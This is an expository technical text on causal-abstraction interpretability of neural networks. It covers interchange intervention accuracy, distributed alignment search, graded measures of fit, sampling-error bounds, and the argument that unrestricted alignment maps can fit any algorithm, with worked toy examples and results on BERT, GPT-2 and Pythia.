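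The share of swaps that a causal model predicts correctly is its interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For one variable *Z* and *n* possible inputs, the formula is:

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ [M(b, Z from s) = τ(N(b, Z from s))]

The sum runs over every base *b* and source *s*. M(b, Z from s) is the causal model's output on *b* when *Z* has the value it takes on *s*, and N(b, Z from s) is the network's output after the matching swap. The hand-built network scores 1. Larger networks have too many input pairs to test them all, so researchers use a random sample. If base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy.

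On this task, chance is about 0.5. If a researcher swaps activations that have no effect, the network's answer stays the same, but the circuit predicts a different answer for the half of all pairs in which the base and source differ in B₁.

A network can give the right answer on every input and still have an IIA below 100%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a small network that decides whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes two sums, 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1. The hypothesis is that the first sum represents the first input and the second sum represents the second. If so, copying the first sum from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1) should change the answer to "true", but 0.45 + 0.5 is only 0.95, so the answer is still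 "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, which gives an IIA of 81.25%. One further training step, designed to make the swaps work, raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's answer on any input, so two networks with identical behavior can fit the same causal model to different degrees.

### Searching for a rotation

In these examples, each variable had its own units, or nearly so. Training rewards correct outputs regardless of how the network encodes variables, and trained networks usually spread a variable over many units, each of which helps to encode several variables.

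Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network for "both true". Its two hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. For example, with the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), putting the source's first input into the base should produce "true", but copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false". If we instead rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees before the swap, the coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Copying the first one and rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, which is "true". All 32 possible swaps work with the rotation, compared with 30 without it. The network represents both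 variables, but along directions that don't line up with its units.

A rotation is one example of a translation, which describes the same states with new variables and loses no information. Under a looser definition, M is an abstraction-under-translation of N if M is a constructive abstraction of *t*(N) for some translation *t*. Geiger and colleagues consider this a necessary condition for saying that a network carries out a given computation. The condition is so permissive that, under a suitable translation, even a circuit that computes C from all four inputs in a single step counts as implementing the circuit with B₁ and B₂. If every translation were allowed, almost any network would match almost any algorithm, so most researchers allow only rotations and other linear maps.

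For a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions to swap, and DAS starts from an arbitrary rotation R. For each base and source, it rotates both sets of activations, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back:

h_new = R⁻¹(P R h_source + (I − P) R h_base)

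P keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to 0, and I − P does the opposite. The network then finishes its computation from h_new. Over many pairs, DAS compares the output with the causal model's prediction and adjusts R to bring the two closer. The network's weights stay fixed.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on three-layer networks trained on hierarchical equality. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the networks solved the task perfectly, even for objects they had not seen in training. The researchers compared three causal models that also solve the task. One computes whether the two objects in each pair are the same, as the circuit does. Another does this only for the first pair, and the third just stores the identity of the first object. The table gives the range of IIA over six combinations of layer size and number of dimensions swapped.

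| Variables in the causal model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is the same | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Whether the first pair is the same | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 |

At layer 1, the circuit fits almost perfectly, but only after a rotation. A direct search through groups of neurons scored at most 0.60, and replacing the alignment that DAS had learned with the closest one that used whole neurons gave 0.73. Scores in later layers are much lower, presumably because the networks have already combined the two comparisons by then. The high scores for the first pair alone are expected, since a network that compares both pairs also compares the first. All of these figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data that DAS learned from, so they may somewhat overstate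 the fit.

The researchers also checked whether the dimensions for "the first pair is the same" instead encoded the identities of the two objects, which later layers could then compare. They ran a second search inside those dimensions for the identity of the first object, and it scored 0.50 to 0.51, no better than chance. This is good evidence that the networks computed sameness itself.

The same check gave a different result for BERT. The researchers used a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The causal model had one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. At layer 9 it reached an IIA of 1.00. But the second search found the identities of the words inside the entailment dimensions, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The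 apparent representation of entailment was mostly a record of the two words. So a perfect IIA doesn't guarantee that the researcher has labeled the representation correctly.

### What a perfect score would establish

If a causal model scored 1 for every pair of inputs and every variable, a researcher could use it to predict the outcome of any such swap without running the network. She would also have good evidence that the activations meet Harding's conditions about information and use.

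In practice, a researcher tests only a sample of the possible input pairs. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), who still use hierarchical equality as a benchmark, note in *PLOT* that a high IIA supports the proposed match only for the pairs tested and doesn't by itself establish an exact abstraction. The match may also fail on new kinds of input. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who solves the task with shapes and faces. If she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, she should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If she can tell them apart but still fails, her internal state represented at best sameness within a limited domain.

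Trained networks rarely reach perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on complex tasks. A single failed swap rules out an exact abstraction, and training a network only to produce correct outputs does not require it to match the researcher's causal model in every case. Researchers therefore treat IIA, one of several possible measures, as the degree to which the abstraction holds.

An IIA of about 0.8 can occur even when the model's representation of the concept isn't blurry. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a logic task with three conditions, *a*, *b* and *c*. The answer is "true" if *a* and *b* both hold, or if *c* holds. The model got 99.7% of test inputs right, and they set aside the ones it got wrong. They then looked for activations that represented the final answer and found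 some at layer 7 of 12 with an IIA of about 0.78.

For each pair of inputs, they checked whether swaps worked in both directions, then grouped together inputs that could be swapped with each other. This gave two groups, one where "*a* and *b*" was false and one where it was true. Swaps nearly always worked within a group and often failed between groups. When "*a* and *b*" is false, the answer depends only on *c*, so activations that track *c* alone look as if they contain the whole answer.

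Arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* each hold half the time, and that the activations perfectly represent *c* and nothing else. If *c* holds in the source, the swap makes the answer "true", as predicted. If it doesn't, the swap produces the predicted answer only when "*a* and *b*" has the same truth value in the base and the source, which has a probability of 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The IIA would then be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. So a partial fit to one concept can come from a nearly perfect fit to another. When Li and colleagues added "*a* and *b*" to the causal model as a separate variable, DAS found activations elsewhere in the same layer that matched it almost perfectly.

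## Choosing a measure of partial fit

An IIA of 0.78 is one measure of partial fit, but other reasonable measures can give very different numbers for the same network and causal model. The phrase "degree of fit" doesn't specify how to score a single mismatch, which interventions to try, or whether to report the average or the worst mismatch.

### The worst case and the average

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) starts from the fact that simple scientific models are rarely exact. The ideal gas law, for example, is slightly wrong about real gases but still very useful. The paper's main example is a model of the equatorial Pacific. The detailed version has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points on a grid. The simple version has one variable for the wind and one for the temperature pattern, which can take the value "El Niño". It roughly predicts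 how a change in the wind would change the temperature.

Exact abstraction requires the same result whether we translate after running the detailed model or before running the simple one. Beckers and colleagues instead measure the distance *d* between the two results, and take the largest distance over all allowed interventions *i* and all inputs *u*:

d_max = max over i and u of d( τ(N(u, i)), M(u, ω(i)) )

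The simple model is an approximate abstraction to within α if d_max is at most α, and an α of 0 gives exact abstraction. The full definition also translates the inputs, using whichever translation makes the distance smallest. If *d* measured differences in temperature, an α of half a degree would guarantee that the simple model is never off by more than half a degree, however the wind was changed.

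The usefulness of the guarantee depends on *d*, which Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose. Suppose a model predicts people's height and gender. A researcher who cares only about height can give errors about gender a weight of 0, and the model could then count as perfect even if it always gets gender wrong.

They also think measuring by the worst case is often too strict. Someone who sets a heater to 70°F doesn't worry that it will superheat one corner of the room and freeze the rest, even though that could produce the right average temperature. So they offer less strict distances for when the inputs have known probabilities. One averages the error over inputs and over the different ways of carrying out an intervention, but still takes the worst result across interventions. Another is the probability that the error reaches some size β, which suits a researcher who can tolerate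 small errors but not large ones.

### A damaged network

These measures can give very different results for the small network that classifies two pairs as alike or not. When the network is intact, the circuit with B₁ and B₂ correctly predicts every swap. If we damage the unit h₁ so that it always outputs 0, the network still treats the first pair (0, 1) as different, because h₂ is 1. But it treats (1, 0) as the same, because both units are 0.

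To test B₁, we copy h₁ and h₂ from a source into a base. The base's own first pair doesn't matter, because the swap overwrites it. If the source starts with (0, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 1), the network gives the answer the circuit predicts. If the source starts with (1, 0), the network receives "same" where it should receive "different", so its answer is always the opposite of the one the circuit predicts. Four of the 16 inputs start with (1, 0), so if all inputs are equally common, 64 of the 256 swaps fail and the IIA is 75%.

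The IIA changes if some inputs become more common than others, even though the network stays the same. The table shows this, assuming the other three first pairs are equally common. It also includes a measure based on Beckers and colleagues' idea of averaging within each intervention and reporting the lowest average. Swaps that set B₁ to "same" always work, so the worst intervention is setting it to "different".

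| Share of inputs that start with (1, 0) | Agreement over all swaps | Agreement when setting B₁ to "different" | Worst single swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | Fails |
| 25% | 75% | 50% | Fails |
| 60% | 40% | 18% | Fails |

If a correct prediction has a distance of 0 and a wrong one has a distance of 1, the worst-case distance is 1 in every row, and would still be 1 if (1, 0) came up once in a billion inputs. For a monitor, that rare case may be the one that matters, though the measure may seem too harsh.

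A researcher can also exclude the failures by choosing which inputs to test. Li and colleagues test only inputs that the model answers correctly, to avoid confusing the model's mistakes with mistakes in their interpretation. The damaged network gives a wrong answer on every input that starts with (1, 0). Without those inputs, 144 swaps remain, all of them work, and the IIA is 100%. That score is correct for the 12 remaining inputs, but a reader who hears that the network "represents whether the first pair is the same" will probably assume the claim covers all 16.

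No other alignment map for these two units would make the exact claim true. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 0) put h₁ and h₂ in the same state, so the map would have to translate that state as both "same" and "different". Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that the abstraction fails whenever two inputs share an internal state but have different values in the causal model.

### Three choices behind a score

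Geiger and colleagues also give a general scheme for graded measures. The researcher chooses a function Sim that compares the two results, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a statistic S, such as the average, that turns many comparisons into one number:

score = S, for i drawn from P, of Sim( τ(Run(N with i)), Run(M with ω(i)) )

She can then set a cutoff η and call the causal model an η-approximate abstraction if it scores above the cutoff.

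Geiger and colleagues compare ordinary addition with a simple model that first rounds each number down to a multiple of ten. The model's answer is then compared with the true sum, also rounded down. For 12 + 13 = 25, the model adds 10 and 10 and gets 20, which matches 25 rounded down. For 17 + 15 = 32, it gets 20 again, but 32 rounds down to 30. The model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which is true of 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits. The average error is therefore 4.5, as Geiger and colleagues report, but the model is never off by that amount, because it is exactly right 55% of the time and off by 10 the rest of the time.

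IIA has the simplest possible Sim, which is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and its statistic is the average. For language models, researchers often prefer finer comparisons. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole probability distributions, *p* and *q*:

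KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln[ p(x) / q(x) ]

It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and grows as they move apart.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same swap. Suppose a causal model predicts that a chat model will refuse with probability 0.95 after a swap, and the actual probability is 0.55. Refusal is the more likely outcome by both probabilities, so the swap counts as full agreement under IIA. But the KL divergence is 0.41, and the logit difference between refusing and complying is 0.2 instead of the predicted 2.9. If the predicted probability is 0.51 and the actual one is 0.49, the swap counts as a failure under IIA, although the KL divergence is below 0.001.

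Researchers face the same choices when they look for the part of a network that performs some task. They also call this part a circuit, and its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness as an average over a task's examples, which can be measured by the KL divergence, by the gap between the circuit's score and the network's, or by the square of that gap. Squaring the gap can change which circuit ranks as more faithful. If one circuit is off by 1 on each of ten examples, and another is exactly right on nine but off by 5 on the tenth, the second has a smaller average gap (0.5 compared with 1) but a larger average squared gap (2.5 compared with 1).

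The choice of interventions can matter as much. To test whether part of a network is enough for a task, a researcher has to replace the activations everywhere else, for example with zeros, averages, or activations from other prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-seeming changes in method often change the faithfulness score significantly.

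*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests whether the better of two candidates at least gets the higher score. The experiment compared same-sized edited versions of reference circuits by their faithfulness scores and by their behaviour on held-out examples. The worse candidate sometimes scored higher, even when the replacement activations came from other prompts. When the replacements were zeros, the higher-scoring but worse candidate did about 25 percentage points worse than the other on average, on both a number-comparison task and an acronym task.

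A researcher must also decide whether to intervene on variables that her causal model leaves out. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, took ten systems with agreed explanations and altered either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched. They tested whether each of more than thirty measures could tell the valid explanations from the broken ones. Only measures that use interventions did so reliably, and only if they also changed the variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant. For a refusal direction, this would mean changing the rest of the layer and checking that the model still refuses the same requests.

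IIA doesn't include this check. It also measures only outputs, so, as Méloux and colleagues point out, the intermediate variables can be wrong even when IIA is perfect. Their measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, includes the check and passed all their tests. But those tests used idealised systems with a universally accepted explanation, and refusal in a chat model has no such explanation yet.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that the right measure depends on the situation. For example, safety might require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some kinds of input but allow a less faithful one for others.

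### Different causal models for different inputs

An average also doesn't show whether the failures have a pattern. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether a causal model that correctly predicts 70% of swaps is mostly right or a completely misleading account of the network. Their solution is to use different causal models for different inputs.

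Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, written as X + Y + Z, and used distributed alignment search to look for possible intermediate results in each layer. Up to layer 4, the network represented the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it represented only the total. In between, the separate numbers and the partial sums all fitted to some extent. X + Y fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y.

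One causal model, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, had perfect IIA at every layer. It adds all three numbers in a single step, so it doesn't describe how the network reaches the total.

A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and assigns a causal model to each group. In one of their illustrations, the network adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once if X is larger. The last of these is the trivial model, so the combination makes a real claim about only 600 of the 1,000 possible inputs. Pîslar and colleagues call this share the strength of the hypothesis:

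strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model ÷ all inputs)

Strength trades off against IIA. If a researcher assigns every input to the trivial model, the IIA is perfect but the strength is 0.

To form the groups, Pîslar and colleagues test every pair of inputs in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps work, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. For each causal model, they rank the inputs by total score and add them to a group one by one, as long as the group's average stays above a chosen threshold. They keep the largest group found for any causal model and repeat this with the remaining inputs. Inputs that no causal model covers go to the trivial model. On the damaged network, with a threshold of 100%, this procedure would assign 12 inputs to the original circuit and leave out the four that start with (1, 0), giving a strength of 75%.

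For the addition task, they analysed layer 7. Combinations covered more inputs than any single causal model when the threshold was 90% or higher, but not when it was 80%. They also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)", and analysed layer 10. With a threshold of 100%, no single causal model covered more than about half of the inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. With a threshold of 80%, each single model already covered every input, so a researcher who accepted an IIA of 80% would have had no reason to try combinations.

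Some improvement is unsurprising, because a combination has more freedom to fit the data than a single model. The logic task has only 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of base and source, and DAS trained on 4,096 examples, so its training data probably included most of the swaps used in the score. The groups are also just lists of inputs, so they don't show which group a new input would belong to.

Li and colleagues address this last problem by training a classifier to assign unseen inputs to groups. In their logic task, the classifier could assign inputs using only the truth values of the three conditions, and a second classifier that used sparse autoencoder features mostly agreed with it. This is fairly good evidence that the groups reflect a real difference in how the network handles the inputs.

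### Sampling error

A score from a random sample of swaps is only an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty. The quantity to estimate is the average score θ over a stated distribution D of inputs and a stated distribution Π of interventions:

θ = E[ Y(X, I) ], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

Y can be any score between 0 and 1, including the match-or-miss score behind IIA.

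If a researcher decides on the number of swaps *n* in advance and draws them independently, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

To get a margin of ε, she needs at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) swaps. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, so a margin of two percentage points takes 4,612 swaps. A margin of one point takes four times as many. Méloux and colleagues report that their measure can stabilize after as few as 30 interventions. With 30 swaps, Hoeffding's margin for a score between 0 and 1 is 25 points. So 30 interventions may be enough to expose a badly wrong explanation, but they are too few to guarantee a precise estimate of the degree of fit.

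The formula requires the draws to be independent, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a researcher samples 100 inputs for the damaged network and tries each one as a source for every base. That makes 10,000 swaps, and the formula gives a margin of 1.4 points. But the score depends only on how many of the 100 inputs start with (1, 0). That number could easily be 20 or 30 instead of 25, which would make the score 80% or 70%.

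The formula also fails if she checks the score as results come in and stops when she likes it. Scores fluctuate, especially early on, so frequent checks give her many chances to stop at a lucky moment. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that contain the true score at every check with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A simple version replaces δ after *n* swaps with 6δ/(π²n²). These amounts add up to δ over all values of *n*, so the total risk of error is at most δ. This makes the intervals wider, with a margin of 4.8 points instead of 2 after 4,612 swaps.

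A more efficient version imagines a gambler who bets against each possible value *m* of the true score. The gambler starts with a capital of 1, and after each result Yₜ multiplies it by

1 + λₜ(Yₜ − m)

where λₜ is the size of the bet, chosen before the result is known. If *m* is the true value, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out every *m* against which the gambler does reach 20. When results vary little, as they do when nearly every swap works, the gambler gets rich quickly from betting on wrong values, so the interval shrinks much faster than Hoeffding's.

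A researcher who tests 100 directions and reports the best needs another correction, because one of them may look good by luck. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates. This raises the number of swaps needed per direction from 4,612 to 10,368 for a margin of two points with *n* fixed in advance.

A researcher may also want to oversample swaps that she suspects will fail. Asiaee allows this if she reduces their weight in the average in proportion to how much she oversampled them. In small trials with five runs each, though, ordinary random sampling required the least testing at the median, both to show that a score was low and to certify that it was high.

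Asiaee tried the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST. The simple models were reduced versions of the network that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. The tests swapped each remaining unit with probability *p*. When *p* was 0.5, the best reduced network with 256 units scored 0.69, and no reduced network reached 0.9. When *p* was 0.1, the same 256-unit network scored 0.99. The betting method needed only 64 samples to certify that this score was at least 0.9, while Hoeffding's needed 1,141. A paper could truthfully report 0.69 or 0.99 for the same two networks, so a reader can't interpret the score without knowing *p*.

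The choice of Sim also mattered, but only for the more disruptive swaps. When *p* was 0.5, one reduced network scored 0.67 on simple agreement and 0.58 on a measure that used KL divergence, and their intervals didn't overlap. Asiaee found no detectable difference between the measures when *p* was 0.2 or less.

A second experiment used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". It tested sets of attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. The procedure runs the model on a corrupted prompt, copies in the activations of the chosen heads from the clean prompt, and measures how much of the lost logit difference *g* comes back:

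recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

If *g* is 4 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted one and 3 after the copying, the recovery is 0.75. The method requires a score between 0 and 1, so recoveries above 1 become 1 and those below 0 become 0. This hides cases where the copying pushes *g* past its clean value or further away from it.

Five sets of 3 to 13 heads each had an average recovery of 0.96 or 0.97. For all 13 heads, the betting method certified a recovery of at least 0.95 after 357 samples, which Hoeffding's method couldn't do within 2,000. But three heads alone recovered 0.964, almost as much as the 0.972 for all 13, so precise estimates of recovery do little to show which set is the right account of the mechanism. Asiaee accepts that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but can't show that the quantity captures the causal structure a researcher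 cares about.

### What to report with a score

Researchers following Asiaee's checklist state the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and the score they average, give an interval, and either correct for the number of candidates or say that they haven't. For a representation claim, they also need to name the causal model and the activations they matched to it, and mention any inputs they left out, such as those the AI model got wrong.

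A score also needs a baseline, which can change with the inputs. For the undamaged network, the chance level is 50% when all first pairs are equally common. If 60% of inputs start with (1, 0) and the other first pairs are equally common, swapping activations that have no effect scores 61%, because the base and source have the same value of B₁ more often.

The most useful addition is probably a breakdown of the failures by type of input. For the damaged network, a researcher could write: "With all 16 inputs equally common, swapping h₁ and h₂ gave the answer that the circuit predicts for B₁ in 75% of the 256 possible swaps, compared with 50% for activations with no effect. All 64 failures had a source that starts with (1, 0)." The test covered every swap, so there is no sampling error to report. A reader who expects 10% of her inputs to start with (1, 0) can work out that her score would be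 90%. A reader who must never misread (1, 0) can tell that the representation isn't good enough for her.

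## Checking that the score comes from the model and not from the mapping

Every IIA score depends on an alignment map, which researchers usually have to learn from data. If the map is flexible enough, it can perform the causal model's computation by itself, and a high score is then hardly any evidence that the network performs that computation.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is completely general. If nothing restricts the map, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, and every interchange intervention works. The proof makes five assumptions:

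- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Two different inputs never put a layer in the same state.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, with room to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task on every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, if we ignore rounding, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights almost surely meet the second one. The damaged network with the dead unit h₁ violates it, which is why no map could support the claim about B₁.

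The idea of the proof is easiest to see with the 16 inputs of the small equality task. Suppose a researcher wants to show that some layer of an undamaged network stores B₁, the variable for whether the first pair is the same. She numbers the inputs from 1 to 16 and picks a map φ that translates the state for input *k* into two new coordinates, both equal to *k*:

φ(h_k) = (k, k)

She assigns the first coordinate to B₁. It identifies the input, so it also determines B₁. Copying it from source *s* into base *b* gives (s, b). If *s* and *b* differ, no input produces this combination, so she is free to decide which activations it translates back into:

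φ⁻¹(s, b) = any unused state that makes the network give the answer the circuit predicts

She can fill in the 16 × 15 = 240 such combinations one at a time. If *s* and *b* are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the network is already right. Every swap therefore works, but only because she has written the circuit's answers into the map as a lookup table. The full proof does this layer by layer for an endless list of inputs. There are always enough states, because those that produce a given answer form a continuous region, which contains more points than any list.

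### Near-perfect scores in random networks

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples. To test this, Sutter and colleagues compared maps that use groups of neurons as they are, linear maps like the rotations in distributed alignment search (DAS), and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. They scored all the maps on examples held out from training.

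On the hierarchical equality task, linear maps showed the familiar sharp drop in fit by layer 3, while non-linear maps fitted the same algorithm almost perfectly at every layer. The drop may therefore show only that the two comparisons are no longer linearly accessible at that layer. But even in untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80% at layer 1, where chance is about 50%.

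A different task provides a better test, because we know which algorithm each network was trained to follow. The network sees three pairs of objects and should answer "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. One algorithm computes whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then checks whether either result is true. Another computes whether the first or last pair matches, then checks whether the middle pair also matches. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to follow one algorithm or the other in their second layer, then tested each network for both.

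| Algorithm the network was trained to follow | Algorithm tested | IIA with a linear map | IIA with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" first | "And" first | About 1.00 | Close to 1.00 |
| "And" first | "Or" first | About 0.75 | Close to 1.00 |
| "Or" first | "Or" first | About 1.00 | About 1.00 |
| "Or" first | "And" first | About 0.65 | About 1.00 |

Unlike the non-linear maps, the linear maps pick out the right algorithm. But even the linear scores need some care, because a researcher who had tested only the wrong algorithm might have reported its score of 0.75 as a decent partial fit.

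The last set of experiments used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model has to name the person who receives something, as in Asiaee's sentence about John giving Mary a drink. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached an IIA of about 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to solve the task around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly at every step, even before training started. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. Their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy but sometimes exceeded it, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

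A random network can score 100% because its activations still contain nearly everything about the text, and for each of the two names, some activations will make the network output it. The map can supply the computation that links the text to the right name.

Flexible maps don't always succeed in practice. On hierarchical equality, all three kinds of map scored about 50% for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples with an IIA of over 99%, but it never got above 55% on the full set of 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity to fit them all. Geiger and colleagues conclude from these experiments that the maps in the theorem are strikingly hard to learn, which seems right for this algorithm but not for the others.

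Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow every map, they will find any variable they look for.

### Rocks and walls

The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a similar problem in 1988. He argued that if computing only requires a mapping from physical states to a program's states, ordinary objects such as rocks compute everything. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B and A, and the atoms in a rock pass through three different arrangements. If we label the first and third arrangements A and the second B, then by that standard the rock has run the program. John Searle made the same point in 1992, arguing that the wall behind him would count as running the word processor WordStar.

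David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that these labels cover only what actually happened. A system that runs a program must also do what the program would have done if its state had been different. He added that a program's state usually has several components, and each must correspond to its own part of the physical system, with the right causal relations between the parts; a rock fails both requirements.

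Interchange interventions seem to satisfy both conditions. They test what would happen if a variable had another value, and each variable has its own coordinates. Geiger and colleagues therefore read the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's argument. One could object that Chalmers meant physical parts, and that a coordinate constructed for the mapping isn't one. But counting only neurons as parts would also exclude the trained equality networks, in which the variables appeared only after a rotation, so we still have to decide which maps to allow.

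Geiger and colleagues mostly accept the surprising conclusion. On their minimal definition, a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, and anyone who had the map could use it to control the network. But they argue that not every such implementation explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on untried inputs, which a lookup table for 16 inputs cannot do.

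### Linear maps and misleading directions

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, which did well in the experiment with known answers. But some networks encode variables non-linearly, and a linear map could miss these. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols as vectors, where a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its size encodes the position. The researchers knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model, so the risk may be small for those models. Still, a researcher can't use linear maps alone to test whether a model's concepts are linear, because the method assumes that they are.

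Linear maps can also produce false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an English language model that chooses "is" or "are" by the number of the subject. They add one unit that records the subject's gender and has no effect on anything later. The unit's value, *g*, is −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. The model's choice of verb depends on *n*, the position along the direction that controls the verb. It prefers "is" when *n* is below 0 and "are" when *n* is above 0. For illustration, suppose *n* is −0.5 for every singular subject.

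Now take the absurd hypothesis that feminine subjects need plural verbs. The base is "The man next to the counter", with g = −1 and n = −0.5. The source is "The woman next to the counter", with g = 1 and n = −0.5. Copying *g* does nothing, because no later layer uses it, and copying *n* does nothing, because it is the same in both sentences. But a researcher could rotate the two axes by 45 degrees:

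u = (g + n)/√2, v = (g − n)/√2

If she copies *u* from the source, keeps *v* from the base and rotates back, she gets g = 0 and n = 0.5. The model then gives "are" the higher probability. The hypothesis passes the test, although the link between gender and number exists only in the map.

Researchers first debated a similar example. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap combines a direction that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction that can change the output but doesn't vary between ordinary inputs. They considered such results unfaithful because the swap relies on a part of the state that later layers don't use. Wu and colleagues, who included Makelov's co-author Atticus Geiger, replied that this doesn't make a result spurious, because a network may store a variable along a direction that later layers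 use only in part. In the example, if plural subjects normally raised both *g* and *n*, copying *u* would transfer the network's actual variable for grammatical number, even though *g* has no effect. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, Wu's group also argued that the verdict depends on how one defines causation, and Jørgensen and colleagues made the same point in 2025.

Also in 2025, Grant and colleagues studied whether an intervention activates directions that are inactive in normal use, and distinguished harmless cases from harmful ones. *Parasite Features* instead examines whether the two directions are related. If they aren't, it calls their combination a parasite feature, even if the model normally uses both directions for other purposes. Under this definition, Makelov's illusions are a special case of parasite features.

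The paper proves that suitable linear maps exist under conditions that many models probably meet. The map has to turn a difference along the separating direction into a push along the steering direction, multiplied by some factor *k*. The push must be large enough to change the answer when base and source belong to different classes, and too small to change it when they belong to the same class:

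k × 2δ_disc > max + δ_steer

k × spread < gap

A suitable *k* exists whenever gap/spread is greater than (max + δ_steer)/(2δ_disc). The two classes lie at least 2δ_disc apart along the separating direction, and "spread" is the largest distance within a class. Along the steering direction, the answer is settled beyond the thresholds at ±δ_steer, "max" is the largest distance of any state from zero, and "gap" is the smallest distance between any state and a threshold. Tight clusters have a small spread, which makes parasites easier to find. A pure rotation can't stretch distances freely, so it needs stricter conditions.

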